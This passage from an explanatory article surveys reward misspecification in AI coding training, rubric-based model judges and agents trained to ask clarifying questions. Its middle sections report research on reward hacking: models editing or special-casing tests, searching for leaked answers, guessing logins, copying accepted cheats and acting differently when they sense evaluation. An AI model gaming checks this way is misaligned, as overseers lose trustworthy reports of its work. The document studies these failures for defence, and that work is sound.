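- For every level of value, the set of achievable states with at least that value is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
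- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. How far depends on u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the third condition is necessary for such a guarantee. They illustrated the result with a content recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of the four the score included.

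A test suite doesn't meet all these conditions. A server that replies in 0.04 seconds earns the same reward as one that replies in 0.4, so the pressure for more speed stops once every run passes. Pass-or-fail scores have this advantage over open-ended ones, but it is limited because developers replace tasks that a model has mastered with harder ones, and the pressure on whatever the tests omit continues.

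Two remedies follow from the same model. One is to stop the system from changing the omitted attributes. With m held at 0.3, training would stop at f = 0.7, where the value is 1.38. This requires some way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other remedy is to keep updating the score so that it covers whatever people care about most at the time. At (0.7, 0.3), a little more effort is worth 0.91 per unit on maintainability and 0.60 on function, so the developer should switch the reward to maintainability. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates bring steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and doesn't change things faster than people can react. People could be slow to react to changes in maintainability, since the evidence may take months to arrive.

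A score can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a small reward for reaching a step on the way to the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a larger reward, but the system must then wait a long time before it can get another, so it scores higher by staying at the step. Partial credit could have this effect in long-running work. The danger is smaller in a coding task that gives a reward once and then ends.

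### A reward as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would specify what the agent earns for every action in every situation. Economists have long accepted that nobody can routinely write one. Most of the reasons have a counterpart in reward design, and the hospital provides an example of each.

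| Why contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in a reward | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every situation | The designer overlooks a side effect | The unconscious patient who arrives at night |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Design and engineering cost too much | Nobody pays an analyst to watch a night shift |
| A court couldn't verify the condition | No known method can train on it | A summary that is "clear at a glance" |
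| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Warnings that nurses will want after a month of use |
| A third party will fill the gaps | The same | The board's decision on emergency access |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Contracts are incomplete too, but they work because people read unwritten terms into them. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room walks round a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A worker who broke the vase could lose money, the job or a good reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase.

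They expect any robust solution to depend on outside norms of this kind, but they don't think designers can simply build in a list of them. For example, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients.

Unlike the robot in the example, a language model has at least read about these norms. But during training, the reward still works like a contract without them.

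A reward can also fail because its writer is wrong about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, call a reward misspecified if following it optimally leaves one of the user's expectations unmet. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward the supervisor would accept therefore sends the system to the wrong switch, and adding detail to the reward doesn't help. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the mistake is in K, the domain knowledge. Mechergui and Sreedharan's remedy is for the system to ask about the outcomes the user expects.

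### Three ways to pass the wrong test

Cheating is only one reason a model might earn a reward for work that people don't want. The word "current" in the request for an allergy summary can help distinguish two of the possible reasons.

If the instructions require the summary to be current, and the model notices that no test checks this and serves yesterday's copy, it is gaming the test against known intent, which researchers usually call reward hacking. If the instructions omit that requirement, a model that serves the copy is honestly meeting an incomplete specification. A model can also guess what the tests require. In the pylint task, a model that chose the name `get_annotation` because it suspected that a hidden test would import it was not breaking any instruction, but it was not working from anything the user had asked for either.

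The reward is the same in all three cases, so researchers can easily mistake one for another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training runs that used a weak verifier for the reward and a stricter one for comparison. The gap between the two scores was meant to measure hacking, but many of the supposed hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak verifier's tests didn't cover.

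### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates gaming by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written description. The "one-off" tasks change the expected result of one test, and the "conflicting" tasks add a test that requires a different result for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flaw. A model can therefore pass only by violating the specification.

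They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 single-function problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The models could see the tests and submit several times. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off single-function problems. The table gives the pass rates on the conflicting repository tasks.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
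| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | – | 55% |
| Strict, with an option to stop and call a person | 9% | 12% | Much smaller reduction |

Wording mattered even more on the conflicting single-function problems, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest. The 92% isn't purely a measure of gaming, because the loosest instructions made two incompatible demands, to follow the description and to pass all the tests. But when a second version left out the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still passed them more than 85% of the time.

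Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test or behaved differently on successive calls. Making the tests read-only blocked the first method but not the others. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on conflicting tasks to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the ordinary, solvable versions. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on conflicting ones.

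### What developers see during training

Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show where the behaviour came from. Training records are more direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an automatic review of training episodes. Another Claude model looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judged whether each attempt had earned a reward.

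In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the reviewer flagged roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. Most attempts therefore seem to fail, although the two sets of environments may not be identical.

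*FrogNano* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its rules for reviewing a small coding agent. Under those rules, gaming is "present" if the agent tried it and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the reward. If an agent weakens a test file but the grader restores the original before running it, the gaming is present but not effective.

The 0.06% covers answers obtained from outside the task. It is not a false-accept rate, because it leaves out programs that a model wrote honestly to meet an incomplete specification. It may also miss cheating that the reviewing model didn't detect.

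Coding environments were also better controlled than computer-use environments, in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. Some of Mythos 5.1's computer-use tasks needed a login but didn't supply one, and training rewarded the model for guessing. In a follow-up test, every released Claude model tried to guess login details. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half rewarded some kind of hacking or left an opening for it, and temporarily removed those from future training. Earlier checks had missed these faults partly because Anthropic ran them with weaker models, which couldn't find the openings.

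Gui (2026) argues in *Coding or Cheating?* that training in environments that leak answers teaches models to look for them. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak, and nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the test didn't vary how the models had been trained. Zhong and colleagues had found more gaming on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results can both be true, because models can solve Gui's easier problems without searching, while the impossible tasks can only be passed by gaming them, and simpler ones may be quicker to game.

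Naman Jain of the coding company Cursor reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. A maintainer might be happy to receive that fix, but rewarding its retrieval in training reinforces searching for a solution that won't exist when the bug is new.

### One sentence about acceptance

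Models from late 2026 vary widely in how often they break a rule to pass a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave six commercial models programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Working alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, the model broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases (44%), compared with 4 of 68 (6%) without it.

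That sentence is true of almost every task in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It also makes the result harder to classify, because a model might read it as a hint that the person cares more about the tests than about the rule. That reading would be a guess about intent, though, and the rule was still in the instructions.

Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had checked the submissions and rejected nearly all the cheats, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

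### Matching the remedy to the cause

Developers can reduce gaming by blocking access to answers, restoring test files before grading, removing environments that reward cheating, and letting the model report a faulty task. The option to stop and call a person worked well for GPT-5 and o3, but a model in training will use it only if reporting a real fault is rewarded at least as much as passing by cheating.

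Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used a method called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code only to pass the tests. The models learned less of that behaviour, with little loss of the skills the training was meant to teach. All four settings used supervised training on flawed examples, so the result may not fully apply to reinforcement learning.

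None of this helps when a model follows instructions that are incomplete. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning will find nothing suspicious. Somebody has to discover the missing requirement and add it to both the instructions and the tests. For the ward, the new test could change a patient's medication and check that the next summary includes the change. Where no test is possible, as with many aspects of maintainability, developers can have people review samples of the work and stop training when the samples get worse.

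Guessing, by contrast, happens when the tests require something the instructions don't mention and the model can't ask about it. The developer should add the detail to the instructions or make the tests accept any reasonable alternative.

Fixing one problem can make another worse. Hiding the tests from the model prevents most gaming, but the model then has to guess any detail that appears only in them, and it can't report a faulty test. Stricter tests catch more bad work but can also enforce one developer's choices, as they did with the helper's name in pylint.

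### Do better models solve the problem?

There is good evidence that gaming has declined in some models. Anthropic's rate of rewarded cheating fell, and Opus 5.5 resisted every faulty test in Vaid's main comparison. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to, the rates were 20% and 37.5%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark built to tempt models, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5.

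The decline probably has more to do with differences in how companies train their models than with capability. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally gamed the tests more, although newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. More capable models also find exploits that weaker ones miss, as happened in Anthropic's computer-use environments. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

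Low rates of shortcuts in tests may also understate how often a model takes them elsewhere. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on this work and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audit gives the concern some support. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the audit found signs in 43% of its test conversations that Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Anthropic's report gives little information about the direction or size of the effect, so nobody outside the company can correct the measured rates for it.

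Inferring intent better should help a model most with guessing and with omissions that general knowledge can fill, so a capable model may write the live program without being told to. But if that program passes 80% of its test runs and the midnight copy passes all of them, further training on the same score will still move the model towards the copy.

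## Scoring with rubrics and model judges

A tester can add a test for whether data is fresh, but nobody can write a test for whether code is easy to maintain or a summary is clear at a glance. For these requirements, developers can have a model grade the work against a rubric, a list of written criteria that are often weighted. A model can do this thousands of times, which people can't.

### From criteria to a reward

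An expert or a strong model writes criteria for each training task and gives each one a weight. A judge, usually another language model, then reads an output and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward for an output y on a task x as the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. An ordinary test suite is the special case with a single criterion, "all the tests pass", and a program as the judge.

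Suppose the ward's nurses have asked for a mark beside every dose that has changed since their last shift, and two attempts at the patch need scores. The rubric weights follow *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), which uses 3 for a must-have, 2 for something important and 1 for something nice to have.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
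|---|---|---|---|
| The summary marks every dose changed since the nurse's last shift | 3 | Met | Met |
| The patch leaves the existing tests intact | 3 | Met | Met |
| The edits stay within the code for the summary | 2 | Met | Not met |
| The new code follows the project's naming habits | 2 | Met | Met |
| The system logs who looks at the dose history | 1 (nurse) or 3 (privacy officer) | Not met | Met |

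With the nurse's weight for logging, A scores 10/11 (0.91) and B scores 9/11 (0.82). With the privacy officer's weight, A scores 10/13 (0.77) and B scores 11/13 (0.85), so training would favour B. If the nurse and the privacy officer compromise on a weight of 2, both patches score 10/12, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

A weighted sum also lets a patch offset a fatal fault by meeting other criteria. A patch that marks no doses but meets the other four criteria is useless to the nurse, yet it scores 8/11 (0.73) with her weights.

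### A rubric is a requirements document

Three of the five criteria would be awkward to test but are easy to write down. Rubrics therefore extend automatic scoring to many quality requirements and to conventions that somebody can state. In Raghavendra's method, an agent explores the repository before writing the rubric, so it can include local conventions that the issue doesn't mention. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also scores how an agent works, for instance whether it keeps repeating a check that doesn't help.

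A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, has a category for criteria that users expect but never state. Someone still has to write these criteria down for the judge. A model can supply the conventions that apply to most hospitals, but not a local fact that nobody has recorded. DNV's surveyors couldn't have written a criterion for their gut feeling about a ship. The nurses could ask for the mark beside changed doses only after using the system for a month, so a rubric written before the installation would have left it out.

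Rubric writers also tend to list what an answer should contain and forget what it should avoid. It is much easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a model classify 12,956 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In rubrics that physicians had written for the benchmark HealthBench, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Similarly, most of the useful tests that the companies in the CiRA comparison lacked were negative cases.

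A rubric's weights settle conflicts between stakeholders. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a weighted sum, but somebody has to choose the weights, and for a generated rubric that is usually a model. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, then gave those labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. When they removed the labels, the trained model's score on HealthBench rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering more criteria seems to have mattered more than weighting them in this experiment, but each rubric came from a single reference answer, so the rubrics probably contained few conflicts.

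### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs. In the main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This method beat the baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

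A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, compared the sources of the score directly.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

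Much of the gain came from having a reference answer. A rubric written without one was only 0.3 points better than simply showing the judge the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA result doesn't have this problem, because GPQA answers are graded against an answer key.

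The table also suggests that a model can write rubrics about as well as people can. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls this an open question for professions where experts disagree about the reference answers. Software design is probably one of them, because there is rarely a single right way to structure a program.

Later studies have reported further gains. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) found that training on expert-written rubrics improved both instruction following and tool use, and that the improvements transferred to other tasks. Even the best model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of its 75 public prompts. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on about four fifths of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert criteria. The average score on the other 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became a third shorter. The researchers also used those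 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to choose among a coding agent's possible next steps. The rubric gave equal weight to following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning and avoiding errors. They kept a finished attempt as training data only if it passed the tests. A model trained on these attempts solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than one trained on attempts selected by tests alone, and it showed fewer bad habits, such as repeating the same command. Hidden tests determined the final score, so the rubric scores couldn't inflate it.

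### Scoring code without running it

Running a repository's tests requires a working copy of its environment for every task, and the results don't distinguish between two patches that both pass. A judge that only reads the code avoids both problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics to choose among patches rather than to train a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and GPT-5 used it to grade 16 patches by another model. When Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the patches, picking the one with the highest score solved 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for picking at random. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 65.6%.

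For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 classified 54% of the unmet criteria as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise wrong. A rubric can therefore catch false accepts, but it also adds many false rejects. The 54% figure is a model's judgment, and the same model had graded the patches.

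Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model for code that needs no written rubric. They collected more than 400,000 attempts by coding agents, kept about 100,000, and labelled each one according to whether it passed the fail-to-pass tests. The reward model reads the whole attempt with its patch and answers YES or NO to whether it resolved the issue. Its score is

s = exp(ℓ_yes) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

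where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the log-probabilities it gives to the two answers. In reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added s to a reward based on tests:

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if it fails them
- −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish

Because s lies between 0 and 1, a failing patch can't score higher than a passing one. The addition helps most when every attempt in a group fails, since the tests alone would then provide no training signal.

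| Reward during training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 51.8% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | – | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests and SWE-RM | 54.8% | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | – | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is 3 points, or 15 of the 500 tasks. The last row shows how much damage a bad reward model can do. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 pass. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, which depends only on the top score, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. But training uses all the scores, and it went smoothly with one version and collapsed with the other.

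SWE-RM was trained on test results, so it can't be expected to recognise what the tests never checked. With 100,000 examples, random label errors may largely average out, but if tests regularly accept code that is hard to maintain, the reward model learns to accept it too. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, partly because their tests might be too strict, which reduces false rejects but not false accepts.

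### How developers combine several signals

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning for software. Rewards from running code were the most common, while rewards from learned preferences were growing fastest. Where no good test exists, as when repairing security flaws, researchers often reward similarity to a reference solution, although code that resembles the reference can still be insecure.

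| How the signals combine | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Common | PPO-Coder adds test results to structural similarity with a reference solution |
| Weighted sum after putting the signals on one scale | Rarely reported | – |
| One signal counts only if another succeeds | Just beginning | Posterior-GRPO rewards good reasoning only when the code passes its tests |
| Tests limit which examples enter the training data | Present, but rarely described as such | AceCoder builds pairs of better and worse programs from test results |
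| Pareto methods, which look for trade-offs where no goal can improve without hurting another | Absent | – |

Masud and colleagues recommend making correctness a condition for the other rewards, rather than summing scores so that a high score on style can offset a failed test. Under this rule, the patch that marks no doses would score 0 instead of 0.73 on the ward's rubric. However, the rule is only as reliable as the test used to check correctness, and it would still reject the pylint patch with a differently named helper.

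No surveyed paper used a Pareto method, even though goals such as speed, security and readability often compete. A Pareto method could give the nurse and the privacy officer several acceptable patches to choose from, whereas a fixed sum of scores sets the trade-off before training starts.

### How often judges agree with experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers professional work in 44 occupations, including software development. For 220 public tasks, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5.

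A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the person's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of 1 − |H − A| over the comparisons, where H and A are their verdicts. By this measure, the automatic grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, so the useful range is narrow and the 5.1-point gap matters more than it would on a scale starting from zero.

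The automatic grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own output. The figures leave out 12 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably, including three in software development that it couldn't handle because it could run only Python. GDPval excludes work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Experts rated 89% of its tasks as well specified, so agreement on ordinary engineering requests may well be lower.

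Model judges do better when they grade single criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models' grades on medical and scientific rubrics with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the vote on about 93% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its errors gave too much credit. The frontier models agreed with human graders about as much as human graders agree with each other on comparable benchmarks. High agreement shows only that a judge can apply a rubric, and the rubric may omit what makes the work good.

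### Why disagreement between experts sets a ceiling

A judge can't be shown to be better than the verdicts used to check it. Suppose that every GDPval comparison has a better product and no ties, and that each expert independently picks the better one with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708, which gives q ≈ 0.82

A judge that was always right would agree with an expert only 82% of the time, because the expert would be wrong in the other 18% of cases. The same calculation implies that GDPval's automatic grader, which agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, was right about 74% of the time.

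The ceiling could also be lower. Suppose experts all agree on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, because they value different things. Their average agreement would again be 71%, but now no judge could agree with them more than 71% of the time, and the automatic grader would already be close to that ceiling. The published averages don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Adding reviewers helps only if they disagree because some of them make mistakes. A majority of three experts would then be right about 92% of the time and would make a better yardstick. If they disagree because their preferences differ, a larger panel would only measure the split more precisely, and somebody would have to decide whose preference counts. Maintainers' judgements of code are uncertain too. METR's reviewers accepted only about 68% of patches their projects had already merged.

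### When the score rises and quality falls

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may become less accurate during training, because the model learns to produce the answers it overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

J = r_true + B + ε

where r_true is real quality, B is the judge's bias, for instance towards long answers, and ε is random noise. Training can raise J by raising either r_true or B.

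Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with one judge and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two they tested and one Gunjal and colleagues had also used, its scores rose sharply while the panel's soon levelled off. At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

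An accurate judge didn't solve the problem. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the model given medical training with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. This is consistent with the rubrics mostly rewarding additions. The panelists were also models, and each training run happened only once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

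*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Coverage of the expected content rose by five points, while appropriateness, which the reward did not measure, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss, which is a reason for caution about Gunjal's HealthBench results.

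These experiments concern medical and scientific answers. A coding agent trained with a similar rubric could learn to add unnecessary comments, checks and documentation, which would make the code harder to maintain.

### Defences

Developers can pay for a stronger judge. In Mahmoud's experiments, using the stronger judge meant that overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

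Developers can also require the judge to give evidence for its scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned high marks partly because they included statements that they were correct. Its revised judge has to quote the text that meets each content criterion, and a separate check removes the credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step, so that the model never optimises against the same rubric twice. It also grades the outputs with a second, stronger judge every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of its scores equally, so if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the scores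 are combined, because in a plain sum extra coverage can offset inappropriate content.

Another option is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could have stopped there without using a panel. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when grading without the rubric. The gap can show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but finding out what the rubric omits requires comparing answers without using the rubric.

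## Rewarding an agent for finding out what is wanted

A rubric can leave out something that the ward's nurses would mention at once if asked, but coding agents rarely ask. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study of real coding sessions, SWE-chat, in which agents sought clarification only 1% to 2% of the time, while users corrected or rejected the agents' work 44% of the time. *SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) puts the rate of corrections and rejections at 41% of turns. Training on complete task descriptions gives agents no reason to ask, so several research groups have built tasks in which agents do better if they ask.

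### Hiding part of a specification

The usual method starts from a coding task that has a full description and hidden tests. A model rewrites the description as a short, vague request for the agent. A second model, the simulated user, answers the agent's questions from the full description. The hidden tests stay the same, so the agent can pass them only by asking for the missing details, guessing them or working them out from the code.

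Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, add a score for the questions to the score for the work:

R = R_task + R_questions + R_preference

The last term rewards the agent for respecting a user's preferences, such as wanting all questions at the start. For R_questions, the simulated user classifies each question by how much effort it takes to answer. If the brief answers every question, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05. The agent loses 0.1 for each question the brief doesn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read code or documentation.

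Suppose the ward's full brief requires the summary to mark every dose changed since the nurse's own last shift and to keep stopped drugs on the list, crossed out. The agent receives only "Nurses keep missing dose changes. Can the summary show them?" The table shows the reward for four attempts, without the preference term.

| What the agent does | Task | Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks since when a change counts, and whether stopped drugs stay on the list | 1 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
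| Asks both, and also what to show for a patient who has just moved from another ward | 1 | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Asks both, and also which database table holds the doses | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Asks nothing and marks changes from the last 24 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues cap the total at 1 during training, so the first attempt still gets the highest reward, 1. The penalty for the database question is sensible, since the agent could have looked in the code. But the brief doesn't mention transfers, so when the agent asks about the transferred patient, the simulated user says it doesn't know and the agent loses 0.1. On a real ward this might be the most useful question, because the new ward's nurses have had no earlier shift with that patient.

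### How much asking helps

King and Flanigan converted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into conversations. An open model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user and was given the text of the issue but not the solution or the tests. They compared an ordinary coding agent with two agents designed to ask the user questions. One was an existing design for resolving ambiguity. The other, which they designed, lists the details it needs, such as the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug, marks the missing ones as unknown, and asks the user to fill them in.

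| Model | Ordinary agent | Asks about ambiguity | Keeps a list of unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

All three agents had the same tool for sending messages, so the gain of 11 to 14 points came from instructions about how to use it. The average cost per task fell from $0.48 with the ordinary agent to $0.38 with the list of unknowns. With that list, GPT-5-mini did as well as the larger GPT-5, which sometimes asked unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail.

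*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder tasks. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries. They chose facts that an agent can't guess and often can't tell are missing until it has started work. One database task, for example, refers to "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". When the agent asks about one of these facts, a model returns the answer. For any other question, it returns "irrelevant question".

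Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of questions that target a missing fact, and recall is the share of missing facts that the agent recovers:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and recovers four of five facts, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

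On the software tasks, four leading models from early 2026 solved between 67% and 85% with full information, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts passed. When they had to ask for missing facts, they solved between 1% and 9%. The drop looks extreme partly because one missing fact is enough to fail a task. The models recovered between 24% and 36% of the facts. A typical task has four, and an agent with a 35% chance of recovering each would recover all of them only 1.5% of the time.

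### A user who corrects the work

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that reveals most of its requirements by correcting the agent's work. They modelled it on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, the "expert nitpicker", who writes short messages and cares about exact details.

The simulated user has the full task description and can read the agent's files. It opens with a vague request and approves any reasonable plan. After the agent submits a version, the user inspects the code and raises one problem at a time until the work matches the description. If the agent asks about something the description doesn't cover, the user leaves the decision to the agent. The user can't see the hidden tests, and its approval doesn't affect the score.

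In one task, the user asked for a way to carry several streams of data over one network connection. After the first version, the user corrected the configuration settings, then the names of six counters, then the form of the function that opens a stream. The user then asked for a missing function that returns a stream's number.

Raghavendra and colleagues adapted 75 tasks, 25 from each of three existing benchmarks, and ran each in its original form and as a conversation.

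| Model | Full description at the start | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
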